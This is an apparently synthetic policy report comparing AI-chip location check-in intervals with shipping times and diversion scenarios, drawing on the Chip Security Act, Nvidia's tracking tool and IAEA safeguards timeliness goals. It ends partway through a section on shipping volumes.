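# How Often AI Chips Must Check In: Intervals Compared with Shipping Times and Training Runs

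## What a chip check-in proves and who requires one

Companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Since 2022 American export rules have limited which of these chips companies may sell to China and to several other countries that Washington regards as a threat, with the tightest limits on the most powerful models. The restrictions are meant to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

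Diversion is the movement of a chip from a buyer or country that the rules allow to one that they forbid, and the chip trade makes it fairly easy. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report. He pointed out that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made elsewhere, so American law enforcement is badly placed to notice when some go missing. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and each sale is another chance to divert it. Tavenner cites one rough estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and journalists have exposed a little over ten schemes, which set only a minimum.

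The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, relies on licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips and inspections abroad. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that officials still had no reliable way to learn where the chips were, and proposed that the chips themselves provide the evidence. A check-in is an event at which someone verifies a chip's identity and location, by network signal, by inspection or by recalling the hardware. The check-in interval is the longest time the rules allow between two successful check-ins of the same chip.

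### How a ping becomes a distance

Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light in glass fibre. No message sent through fibre can travel faster than about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, for instance a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends the result back. A recording of an old reply would fail, because the number would be wrong, and so would a reply from some other chip, because it would lack the key. The server times the exchange, halves the round trip to get a one-way delay, and converts the delay into the farthest the chip can be:

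maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

The halving holds even if traffic runs faster in one direction than the other, because the signal still has to cover the distance twice.

IAPS calculated this for a landmark in Osaka, using real ping data. For a chip in Tokyo, the one-way delay is 4.665 ms, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km. For a chip in Shanghai, it is 24.24 ms, which gives 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a signal would take 6.8 ms each way even over a straight cable, and a chip with a one-way delay of 4.665 ms cannot be there.

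A 24 ms delay places a chip within 4,848 km of Osaka, a radius that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. A chip in Tokyo on a slow or badly routed connection could produce the same delay as one in Shanghai, so a long delay fails to confirm that the chip is where it should be but doesn't show that anyone has diverted it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald, who for this reason describes the method as ruling places out.

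A 933 km radius around Osaka stops short of China but reaches into North Korea, so a real system would need a second landmark to clear the Tokyo chip completely. Landmarks near a border need faster replies, and one 150 km from the border can clear a chip on its own only if the round trip takes less than 1.5 ms.

An unsigned engineering proposal that shares the IAPS title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how this would work in practice. Each chip would carry a signed certificate from the factory. Since most GPUs can't run the protocol, an ordinary processor beside the GPU would relay the GPU's signed messages. The owner would have to open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks. Each landmark would take about 20 readings and keep the shortest, because congestion can only add delay. The landmarks would also ping one another to measure how delay and distance usually relate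 in that region. They would then estimate distance from a curve that covers about 95% of those readings, instead of from the speed of light. The estimate would be tighter but less certain, because the curve, unlike the speed-of-light limit, can be wrong. The proposal cites research with median errors under 100 km, but notes that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

The same proposal would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, although a chip can pass in milliseconds. A check-in interval of a few hours would therefore probably be too short for the system to tell a smuggled chip from one with a bad connection.

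### What a successful check-in leaves open

A successful ping shows that a particular chip was powered, connected and within a certain distance of a landmark at one moment. It does not show where the chip was before or afterwards. If a chip passes from the same building in Tokyo on the first day of two successive months, it may never have moved, or it may have spent part of the month in another country. The second is possible only if someone could ship it out, install it, use it and bring it back in time, which depends on the length of the interval and the speed of freight and technicians.

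The ping also carries no information about what the chip computed. IAPS considers this an advantage, because owners can make a verifiable claim about location without letting anyone monitor their work. But it also means a check-in can't distinguish a chip running a hospital's software from one training a model for a sanctioned laboratory, or identify a remote user. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. All of those chips could pass every check-in. The Commerce Department has addressed remote access in a separate rule, which it announced on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

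A missed check-in is harder to interpret than a completed one. A chip may miss a check-in because it is being smuggled, but also because it is under repair, switched off, behind a misconfigured firewall or still in its box. Inspection works better for chips still in their boxes, since an inspector can read the serial number on a server that nobody has plugged in. But the inspector has to travel to the site, and the owner has to let them in.

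Because of that difference in cost, short intervals are realistic only for pings. Once the landmarks exist, a daily ping costs little more than a monthly one, whereas thirty inspections cost roughly thirty times as much as one. IAPS guessed that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is more cautious and calls the cost feasible but non-trivial, but its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

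CSET recommends a centralised ping-based system, with inspections to follow up leads. It judged methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and in Feldgoise's account only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. GPS fails because its signals may not reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. CSET would have BIS let each company choose its own method at first, then impose a standard after a testing period. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales, and a third party certified by BIS would run the servers.

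CSET's recommendation comes with a warning that location checks have serious shortcomings, which it thinks people have neglected. It expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. IAPS accepts that technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate the method. A passed check is therefore better evidence when it comes from a small reseller than from a state-backed operation.

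### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

As of early December 2026, the main American proposal for compulsory checks, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law but has not yet been enacted. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by Rep. Huizenga's office, would have required location verification for exported chips within 180 days of enactment. A House committee approved a rewritten text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

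The latest step came on 3 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, had agreed to put the Act in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources expected Congress to release the text within days and said the bill had changed very little. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and they have passed one every year for half a century.

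The fullest public wording from the summer is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the congressman offered to the House defence bill in June. Under it the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products sent abroad. Four kinds would qualify:

- on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
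- attestations from an American-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

This is looser than the 2025 bill, whose purpose was location verification. An attestation rests on the company's continuous control over the hardware. It isn't a check-in in the sense above, because nobody has to verify any particular chip at any particular moment. The amendment also rules out kill switches and compulsory hardware changes for location checks, so any ping system under it would have to run on software or firmware.

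Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, acted without waiting for Congress. On 30 November it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. BIS could use the results in its audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the company will check customer sites after delivery and that the tool, which dates from 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a change of tone. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But 100,000 is less than a quarter of the number of smuggled chips in the estimate Tavenner cites, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*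 found that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedures and no penalties for customers who refuse.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The hearing settled nothing about check-ins. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records and, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), was willing to subpoena its board.

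Huang testified that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible smuggling. He said Megaspeed blocked some of these attempts and Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. He also said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. During that time no ping can reach them, and an inspector sees only what the customer agrees to unpack.

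### How often

None of the texts and announcements below that call for location checks specifies how many days apart the checks should be.

| Requirement or proposal | Form of check | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 wording in Huizenga | On-site audits or inventories | "periodic" |
| Same | Company attestations | "periodic" |
| Same | Ping-based location verification | none given |
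| Nvidia's announcement, as CBS News reported it | Fleet Intelligence and site checks after delivery | none given |
| The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Ping-based location verification | "regular" |
| Commerce Department's Data Center Validated End User programme | Written report | six months |

"Periodic" could mean weekly or once every five years. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal training, also objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word doesn't require inspections to be unannounced. The June wording of the ping option doesn't even say "periodically", so on a literal reading a single ping after installation might satisfy it, though Commerce seems unlikely to accept that. The time allowed after a failed check is just as vague. The final rule "may" require companies to report failures to BIS after a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism,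 whereas the March committee text that Rehman quotes made reporting mandatory.

Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, approved foreign data centres can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but they must report to the Commerce Department twice a year. That six-month interval is the only one here that a regulator has written down, though a report is weaker than a check-in because it is the owner's own account. The June wording would let the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and company according to the risk of diversion, so a data centre in Malaysia could have to check in much more often than one in Norway.

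## How much working time a diverted chip gains between two check-ins

Whether six months is too long depends on how much a diverted chip could compute elsewhere before its next check-in. The chip can't compute while it is being shipped, so travel time reduces its working time. If the owner wants it back in its rack for the next check-in, the return trip reduces that time too.

The calculation involves the check-in interval, I, and three other quantities. The grace period, g, is the time after a due date before a missed check-in counts as an alarm. The move time, m, is the total time needed to remove and pack the hardware, transport it door to door (including customs and waiting), and reinstall and test it. The unobserved working time is how long a diverted chip can compute before it misses a check-in.

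A regulator chooses the check-in interval and the grace period, while the time needed to move the chip depends on freight, customs and technicians. The unobserved working time is what remains of the interval and grace period after the move. With no grace period, a 30-day interval gives a smuggler 30 days of computing only if the chip moves instantly.

Grace periods are also easy to overlook because rules don't always call them that. For example, the June 2026 wording of the Chip Security Act allows a "reasonable time" after a failed check but doesn't specify how long. The hours or days that a ping system may wait before it flags a chip are also a grace period.

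The formulas and day counts below are this report's own and do not appear in the works named here. The move times are illustrative round numbers, and shipping and installation records are needed to determine which is realistic.

### Leaving for good

In a one-way diversion the owner never intends to bring the chip back. Suppose the chip passes a check-in on day 0 and the next one is due on day I. The best time to leave is straight after passing. The chip is running at its new site on day m, and nobody expects to hear from it until day I, so:

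unobserved working time, one way = I − m

If m is longer than I, the answer is zero, because the check-in falls due while the chip is still on the road. With a grace period, the chip can work a little longer before anyone raises an alarm:

working time before the alarm, one way = I + g − m

The gain is also zero when the move takes longer than the interval and grace period combined. With a move time of 10 days and an interval of 30 days, the chip works for 20 days, from day 10 to day 30. A grace period of 7 days delays the alarm until day 37 and raises the total to 27 days.

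A diverted chip's working time is the check-in interval plus the grace period minus the moving time, or zero if that total is negative. With a weekly interval, no grace period and a 10-day move, the chip gains no working time, because 7 − 10 is negative. A one-week grace period raises the total to 7 + 7 − 10, or 4 days. A regulator who chose a weekly interval because nobody could move a chip in a week would lose part of that protection by adding the grace period.

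I − m is also the most working time a diverted chip can gain between two check-ins. A chip that leaves 12 days after its check-in loses 12 days of work, so a thief who takes a server when the chance arises will usually get less than an owner who plans the departure around the due date.

A regulator can also use the formula to set the interval. If it will tolerate at most W days of work before the alarm, the interval can be W + m − g. For 20 days of work, a 10-day move and 5 days of grace, that is 25 days. For each extra day of grace, the interval must be one day shorter.

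### Coming back for each check-in

Some diverters will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large AI training runs, calls such a party a "covert adversary". A covert adversary has to use returning diversion, which means bringing the chips back in time for every check-in.

The chip again leaves on day 0 and starts work on day m. But it has to be home and able to check in on day I, and the journey back takes another m days, so it has to stop work on day I − m. What remains is the time between the two:

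unobserved working time, returning = I − 2m per cycle

This figure, like the one-way figure, is set to zero when negative. At I = 2m, the chip has to start back as soon as it has arrived and passed its tests, so returning diversion gains no working time when the interval is no more than twice the move time. For intervals between m and 2m, a diverter can still gain working time by never returning the chip, but can't get it back for its next check-in. With a 10-day move and a 15-day interval, for example, a chip gets 5 days of work if it never returns and none if it must.

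If the trip home takes longer than the trip out, the sum of the two travel times replaces 2m. The return can be slightly shorter when the check-in is an inspection rather than a ping, because an inspector may accept a server that isn't plugged in.

If moving a chip takes 10 days each way, a diverted chip that leaves for good gains 0, 20, 80 or 170 days of work at check-in intervals of 7, 30, 90 or 180 days, respectively. A chip that has to return for its next check-in gains 0, 10, 70 or 160 days.

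The working times for a chip that returns for each check-in look only a little smaller, but the travel time is lost in every interval. Over 360 days with monthly check-ins, the chip makes 12 round trips and works for 120 days, so it spends twice as long travelling as computing. Quarterly check-ins would mean 4 round trips and more than double the working time, to 280 days. Half-yearly check-ins would mean 2 round trips and 320 days of work. Each trip also costs money and adds a risk of customs inspection or damage.

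A grace period can also help a returning diverter, depending on how the rules count the next interval. If a late check-in carries no penalty and the next interval starts from the day it happened, the chip can check in every I + g days indefinitely. A 20-day interval should rule out returning diversion when the move takes 10 days each way, but 5 days of grace on those terms would allow 5 days of work in every cycle. If the due dates are fixed in the calendar, a late check-in leaves less time before the next due date, so the diverter gains the extra days only once.

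### How much depends on the move time

The table repeats the calculation for move times of 3 and 30 days, again with no grace period. Three days would be a fast, well-rehearsed move, and 30 days a slow one with long waits. Each figure is the number of days the chip can work before it misses a check-in. For a returning chip, the figure is per cycle.

| Interval | One way, m = 3 | Returning, m = 3 | One way, m = 10 | Returning, m = 10 | One way, m = 30 | Returning, m = 30 |
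|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 27 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 87 | 84 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| 180 days | 177 | 174 | 170 | 160 | 150 | 120 |

With a one-day interval, every column would be zero. Each extra day of move time reduces the chip's working time by one day if the diverter only moves it out, and by two days if the diverter also brings it back.

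With a 180-day check-in interval, shipping time matters little to a diverter who does not plan to return the chip. Lengthening the move from 3 days to 30 cuts working time from 177 days to 150. With a 30-day interval, the same delay cuts working time from 27 days to none. A half-year interval therefore leaves a diverter several months of computing even if shipping estimates are imprecise, but the case for or against a weekly or monthly interval depends on precise shipping data.

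Overestimating the move time is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose a regulator believes that a move takes 10 days each way and sets a 20-day interval to stop returning diversion. If a move really takes 3 days, the chip can work 14 days out of every 20 and still pass each check. If it really takes 30, the interval is stricter than necessary and puts some extra burden on honest owners. Regulators therefore have reason to plan around the fastest move a well-prepared diverter could make, even if the average move is much slower.

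### What the sums take for granted

The formulas assume that the owner knows the check-in schedule. An owner who didn't know it couldn't time a chip's departure for the day after a check-in or be sure of getting the chip home for the next one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists short-notice requests for the owner to return chips as one option. Such requests would give a diverter only the notice period to get a chip home.

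These estimates also assume that a single chip with one check-in due date is useful by itself. A large training job can't start until the last server it needs is running, so the relevant shipping time is that of the slowest necessary shipment. A fleet whose due dates fall on different days is harder to divert, because some of its chips are always about to be due.

The formulas count days from a successful check-in, so they don't cover a chip that disappears on its way to the customer and never checks in. They also don't cover remote users, because the chips those users rely on never move.

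Finally, the calculations assume that a chip passes a check-in only if it is where it should be. This assumption can fail even when an inspector visits in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of displaying non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. If the allegation is true, the length of the interval made no difference to those servers. Where check-ins can be faked, the figures in the table are too low.

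### How nuclear inspectors chose their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors check that states aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, and they have to decide how long they can wait between visits to a site.

In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2002) defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive device. It defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and says this should roughly match the conversion time. It uses conversion times to set three target detection times, called timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

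| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

The IAEA calls the material in the top two rows unirradiated direct-use material, because a weapon-maker could use it without enriching it further. Irradiated fuel has been in a reactor, and its plutonium has to be separated from radioactive waste products before a weapon-maker can use it. Material in the bottom row needs still more processing.

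The goals follow the principle only loosely. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. For plutonium metal, the one-month goal is three to four times the estimated conversion time. A state that removed plutonium metal right after an inspection could finish making components 20 to 23 days before inspectors were due back. This is the same subtraction as I − m, with conversion time in place of move time. The IAEA doesn't explain in its definitions why it accepts that gap. Cost is a plausible reason, since inspecting every store of plutonium metal weekly would take a great many inspectors.

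The IAEA assumes that the diverter is fully prepared, with the secret conversion plant built, the process tested on dummy material and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb finished. The equivalent for chips is a data centre that already has power, cooling, racks and cabling, with technicians waiting for the delivery. That makes m as short as freight allows.

The IAEA also leaves transport out of conversion time. A chip regulator who did the same would set the check-in interval equal to W, the number of working days that would do real harm, and treat the move time as a safety margin. But the move accounts for most of the delay for chips, so leaving it out would make intervals much shorter than the formulas above require and add checks on honest owners.

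The IAEA has never applied its one-month, three-month and one-year goals to every state in the same way. It may set longer ones for a state once it has concluded that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The June wording of the Chip Security Act would allow similar variation between regions and companies.

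The goals are also less central than they were. In the current edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2022) keeps the same conversion times and still uses them to work out how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion under its standard criteria. But it has moved towards a customised plan for each state, and the glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. The goals are more useful for showing how to reason about an interval than for deciding what interval a chip regulator should set.

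### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Chips are easier to check than plutonium in at least one way. The IAEA warns that a site may borrow material from another site during an inspection to cover for what is missing. Nuclear material in powder or liquid form has no individual identity, so a borrowed batch can pass for the missing one. If a chip signs its replies with its own secret key, no other chip can stand in for it unless someone has extracted the key. A diverter who brings the chip back for each check-in therefore has to move it twice per cycle.

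The comparison is weaker on what happens after the deadline. Building a weapon uses up the material, and other governments can prevent this only if they discover the diversion in time. The conversion time is therefore a real deadline. A diverted chip has no comparable deadline, because it is useful from the day it starts running and keeps computing after its absence is discovered.

Suppose a chip stays useful for four years, or 1,460 days, and nobody ever recovers it or switches it off. After a 10-day move, it has 1,450 days of work left. With monthly check-ins, 20 of those days, or 1.4%, come before the missed check-in. With half-yearly check-ins, 170 days, or about 12%, come before it. Either way, the chip does most of its work after the authorities could have known it was gone. When a chip is diverted permanently, the interval mainly determines when the warning comes. How useful the warning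 is depends on what officials do next and how quickly they do it. Avellar and Grunewald similarly note that all the methods they describe are designed to detect violations and need investigation and enforcement behind them.

A chip that can stop itself is an exception. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a signed digital licence to run at full capacity and shuts down or slows when the licence runs out. The check-in date would then be close to a real deadline, because a diverted chip couldn't get a new licence.

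A diverted chip's working time would depend on how its licence measures use. If the licence expired on a calendar date, a chip that left straight after renewal would work for I − m days and then stop. O'Gara and colleagues report that one researcher prefers a licence that counts clock cycles. A cycle count may be harder to tamper with than a clock, but a chip would use none of its allowance in transit, so a licence for 30 days of full-speed work would give a smuggler all 30 days however long the journey took.

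*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Texas A&M engineers, describes a version that works by radio. The chip would halt when a short lease lapses, and isolated missed checks would not get it flagged. The paper leaves the length of the lease to policy. Neither kind of chip is likely to be compulsory soon, since the June wording of the Chip Security Act rules out kill switches.

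Part of the nuclear reasoning still applies to what the chips produce. Shavit notes that someone who trains a model in violation of a rule can then copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, without being detected. Recovering the chips after that doesn't undo the harm. The trained model is therefore the closest equivalent of the finished weapon component, and the time a training run takes on the diverter's chips is the closest equivalent of conversion time.

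Shavit's scheme works roughly this way, although it checks what chips have computed rather than where they are. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips in every monitoring period, which is 30 days in the worked example, and so catch a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. To catch it before it finished, they would set the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden amount of computing and sample continuously.

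Shavit calculated how many inspections would be needed in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips a year per inspector, that is about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A violator would gain little by spreading a run over more months to use fewer chips at a time, because inspectors would have more chances to sample each chip. A diverter who knows the due dates and returns the chips for them is in a much better position, since the chips are home for every check-in.

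Checking more often also does nothing about sites that inspectors don't know of. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's earlier system, designed around the facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded largely by strengthening the search for undeclared sites, which is a separate job from visiting declared ones on time. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest version of the system. A check-in interval has the same limit as the earlier system because it applies only to chips that someone has listed.

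## How far chips can be shipped in a day, a week or a month

Transit time is the part of the move time between a server leaving one building and reaching another. It is typically about five days for a server flown to mainland China from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan, Japan or the Gulf states. The flight takes only one and a half to eight hours of that.

Companies can lawfully install controlled chips in all of these places but can't freely send them on to China, so the times below are for lawful freight of ordinary electronics of similar size and weight. Smuggled goods may take longer if they pass through extra companies or countries.

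The route times are estimates. They assume that aircraft average 800 km an hour and need an extra half hour for take-off and landing, that container ships average 16 knots (about 700 km a day), and that a truck with one driver covers 600 km a day. The World Bank has measured some of the waiting times, and the rest are rough assumptions.

### Most of an air shipment is waiting

A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, collects the servers and takes them to a warehouse near the airport. It may hold them there until it has enough cargo for the same destination to fill its space on a plane, a practice called consolidation. The servers also need export clearance, a security screening and a flight with room for them. After landing, they wait again for import clearance and a truck.

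The World Bank tracks only part of the shipping time. Its *Methodology* for logistics indicators defines import dwell time at an airport as the time from when cargo is ready for collection until it clears customs and leaves. The World Bank's *Connecting to Compete 2023* (2023) reports that containers wait 4 to 8 days at the port in most countries and that airport delays are a quarter to a half as long, which implies 1 to 4 days at the airport. The World Bank counts anything over 4 days as excessive.

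| Stage | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection, consolidation, export clearance, waiting for a flight | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| Flight | 1.5–8 hours | 1.5–8 hours | 1.5–8 hours |
| Import clearance and release from the airport | 6 hours | 2 days | 7 days |
| Delivery by truck | 6 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
| Total, rounded | 2 days | 5 days | 14 days |

The typical import clearance time of two days is within the World Bank's implied range. The other ground times are assumptions. The fast column is for a shipper who pays for priority and has the paperwork ready, and whose shipment is not inspected.

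The flight typically takes up between 1% and 6% of the total shipping time. Dubai is more than eight times as far from Guangzhou as Taipei is from Shanghai, but the longer flight adds only about six and a half hours to a five-day shipment. Even a flight halfway round the world would take about 25 hours if a plane could make it without stopping. For air freight, distance therefore matters little once the check-in interval exceeds a few days. The shorter flight is not a good reason to check chips in Taiwan more often than chips in the Gulf, though a regulator might have other good reasons to do so.

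Paying more can shorten the waiting, but it can't make the flight much faster. A shipper can avoid consolidation, for example, by chartering a whole aircraft. Customs is harder to speed up, and an inspection can add days regardless of what the shipper has spent.

AI equipment already normally ships by air. More than two-thirds of AI-related trade by value went by air in 2025, according to Food Logistics. These goods made up 53.5% of the value of all air cargo but only 7% of its volume. A pallet of servers at a cargo terminal would therefore not stand out, and it is valuable enough to justify the price of fast shipping.

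### Sea and road

Container shipping is much slower. The World Bank calculated from 2.5 million container movements in 2022 that, across all the world's routes, a container takes an average of 44 days from entering the port of export to leaving the port of import, with a standard deviation of 10.5 days. Containers spend a little over 60% of that time on ships and the rest, up to about 17 days, waiting in ports.

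Routes from East and Southeast Asia to China are shorter than the world average, so they need their own estimates. The typical sea times below include one day to truck the container to port, two days because shipping lines usually stop accepting containers 48 hours before departure, and three and a half days for the average wait for a weekly service. They also include six days in the port of import, the middle of the World Bank's usual range, and one day for delivery.

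The last sea column adds a transshipment, in which the container changes ships at a port along the way. Nearly half of all containers are transshipped, and each transshipment adds about 18 days, according to UzDaily's *World Bank Introduces New Logistics Index LPI 2.0*.

| From | Direct flight (hours) | Air, door to door (days) | Direct voyage (days) | Sea, door to door (days) | Sea with one transshipment (days) | Road, door to door (days) |
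|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 33 | none |
| Japan | 3 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 35 | none |
| Thailand | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 36 | 6 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 36 | 10 |
| Singapore | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 36 | 11 |
| Gulf states (Dubai) | 8 | 5 | 13 | 27 | 45 | not realistic |

A shipper who reached the port just before the deadline, and whose container cleared the port of import in three days, could cut the direct sea times to between 8 days from Taiwan and 20 days from Dubai. Three days is about as fast as ports get. According to the World Bank's *Why smarter logistics are essential for trade growth and jobs*, containers leave the most efficient ports in under three days and the least efficient in more than three weeks, a difference longer than any voyage in the table.

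Container ships pass through Chinese ports relatively quickly. International container ships averaged 1.61 days in major Chinese ports in December 2025, compared with 2.34 days in 11 major ports elsewhere, according to the Shanghai Shipping Exchange's *Average Port and Berth Dwell Time of Deep-Sea International Container Vessels*. Kuehne+Nagel's *Global container ports strain as performance index shows turnaround times rising* describes a ranking in which four of the five best-performing ports of 2025 were Chinese. These figures measure only how long ships stay, and a container can sit on the quay for days after its ship has left.

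Shipping times by sea from the Gulf are the least dependable. The performance of Middle Eastern ports slipped in 2025 as the Red Sea crisis disrupted schedules, according to the freight company Kuehne+Nagel. UNCTAD (2025), the United Nations trade and development body, found that ships' turnaround times held steady in 2024 while congestion and handling times rose. S&P Global's *Container Port Performance Index 2025 Reveals Ports' Pivotal Role in Supply Chain* (2026) describes continuing pressure on ports from conflict, extreme weather and volatile markets.

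Trucks can reach China from Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Bangkok is about 1,800 km by road from Kunming, in south-west China, with two border crossings. Kuala Lumpur is about 3,300 km from Kunming with three crossings, and Singapore about 3,650 km with four. The typical times include one day for loading and one at each border. With two drivers taking turns and half a day at each border, the journey takes 3 days from Thailand, 5 from Malaysia and 6 from Singapore. With three days at each border, it takes 10, 16 and 19 days.

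Road freight from Thailand is therefore nearly as fast as air freight, but each additional border crossing slows it. The road estimates are the least reliable in the table because the World Bank has no global data set for trucks comparable to the one it uses for ships.

### What lies within reach

The table below shows where a single shipment would be at the end of each interval if it left right after a check-in. Unlike the move times in the previous section, these figures don't include the time needed to remove, reinstall and test the servers.

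| Time since departure | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | At the airport of departure, about to fly | In a warehouse near the airport of departure | Same |
| 3 days | Delivered in mainland China by air from all six places, or by road from Thailand | Landed in China, waiting for customs | Still waiting for a flight |
| 7 days | Delivered by road from Malaysia and Singapore as well | Delivered by air from all six places, or by road from Thailand | Landed in China, waiting for customs |
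| 30 days | Delivered by any mode | Delivered by air, by road or on a direct ship | Delivered by air or road; containers that changed ships are still on the way |
| 90 days | Delivered by any mode | Delivered by any mode | Delivered by any mode |

A daily check-in would therefore catch ordinary freight before it arrived. A shipper could in principle beat the times in the fast column, most easily from Taiwan or Japan, but would have to arrange in advance for an aircraft on standby and customs officers ready at both ends. Whether a three-day interval would catch a shipment depends entirely on who is shipping it. After 30 days only a slow container is still travelling, so a monthly interval doesn't stop anyone from flying the chips to China and has to work in some other way.

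If diverted chips are shipped back, each cycle takes about 4 days of transit in the fast case and about 10 in the typical case. The return trip is probably no quicker than the outbound one. According to the World Bank, containers wait an average of 3 days at port in Singapore and 4 in the United Arab Emirates. The same ratio as before gives an airport wait of roughly one to two days.

Average shipping times also understate how hard it is to return chips by a due date. The World Bank found long tails in its delivery times, which means that shipments far later than the average are common. A diverter who never brings the chips back can tolerate a late delivery, but one who has to meet a due date must allow extra days on every return trip. Suppose that, even with some slack, each return has a 5% chance of arriving late, and that the delays are independent. With monthly check-ins, the chance of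 at least one late return in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With quarterly check-ins it is about 19%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the risk would also build up quickly at similar rates.

### What changes with volume

A single AI server is easy to ship. The DGX H100, which holds eight H100 GPUs, weighs 130 kg, according to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. Each server ships on its own pallet, which weighs 191 kg loaded and takes up about 0.8 cubic metres. That is about 24 kg of freight per GPU.

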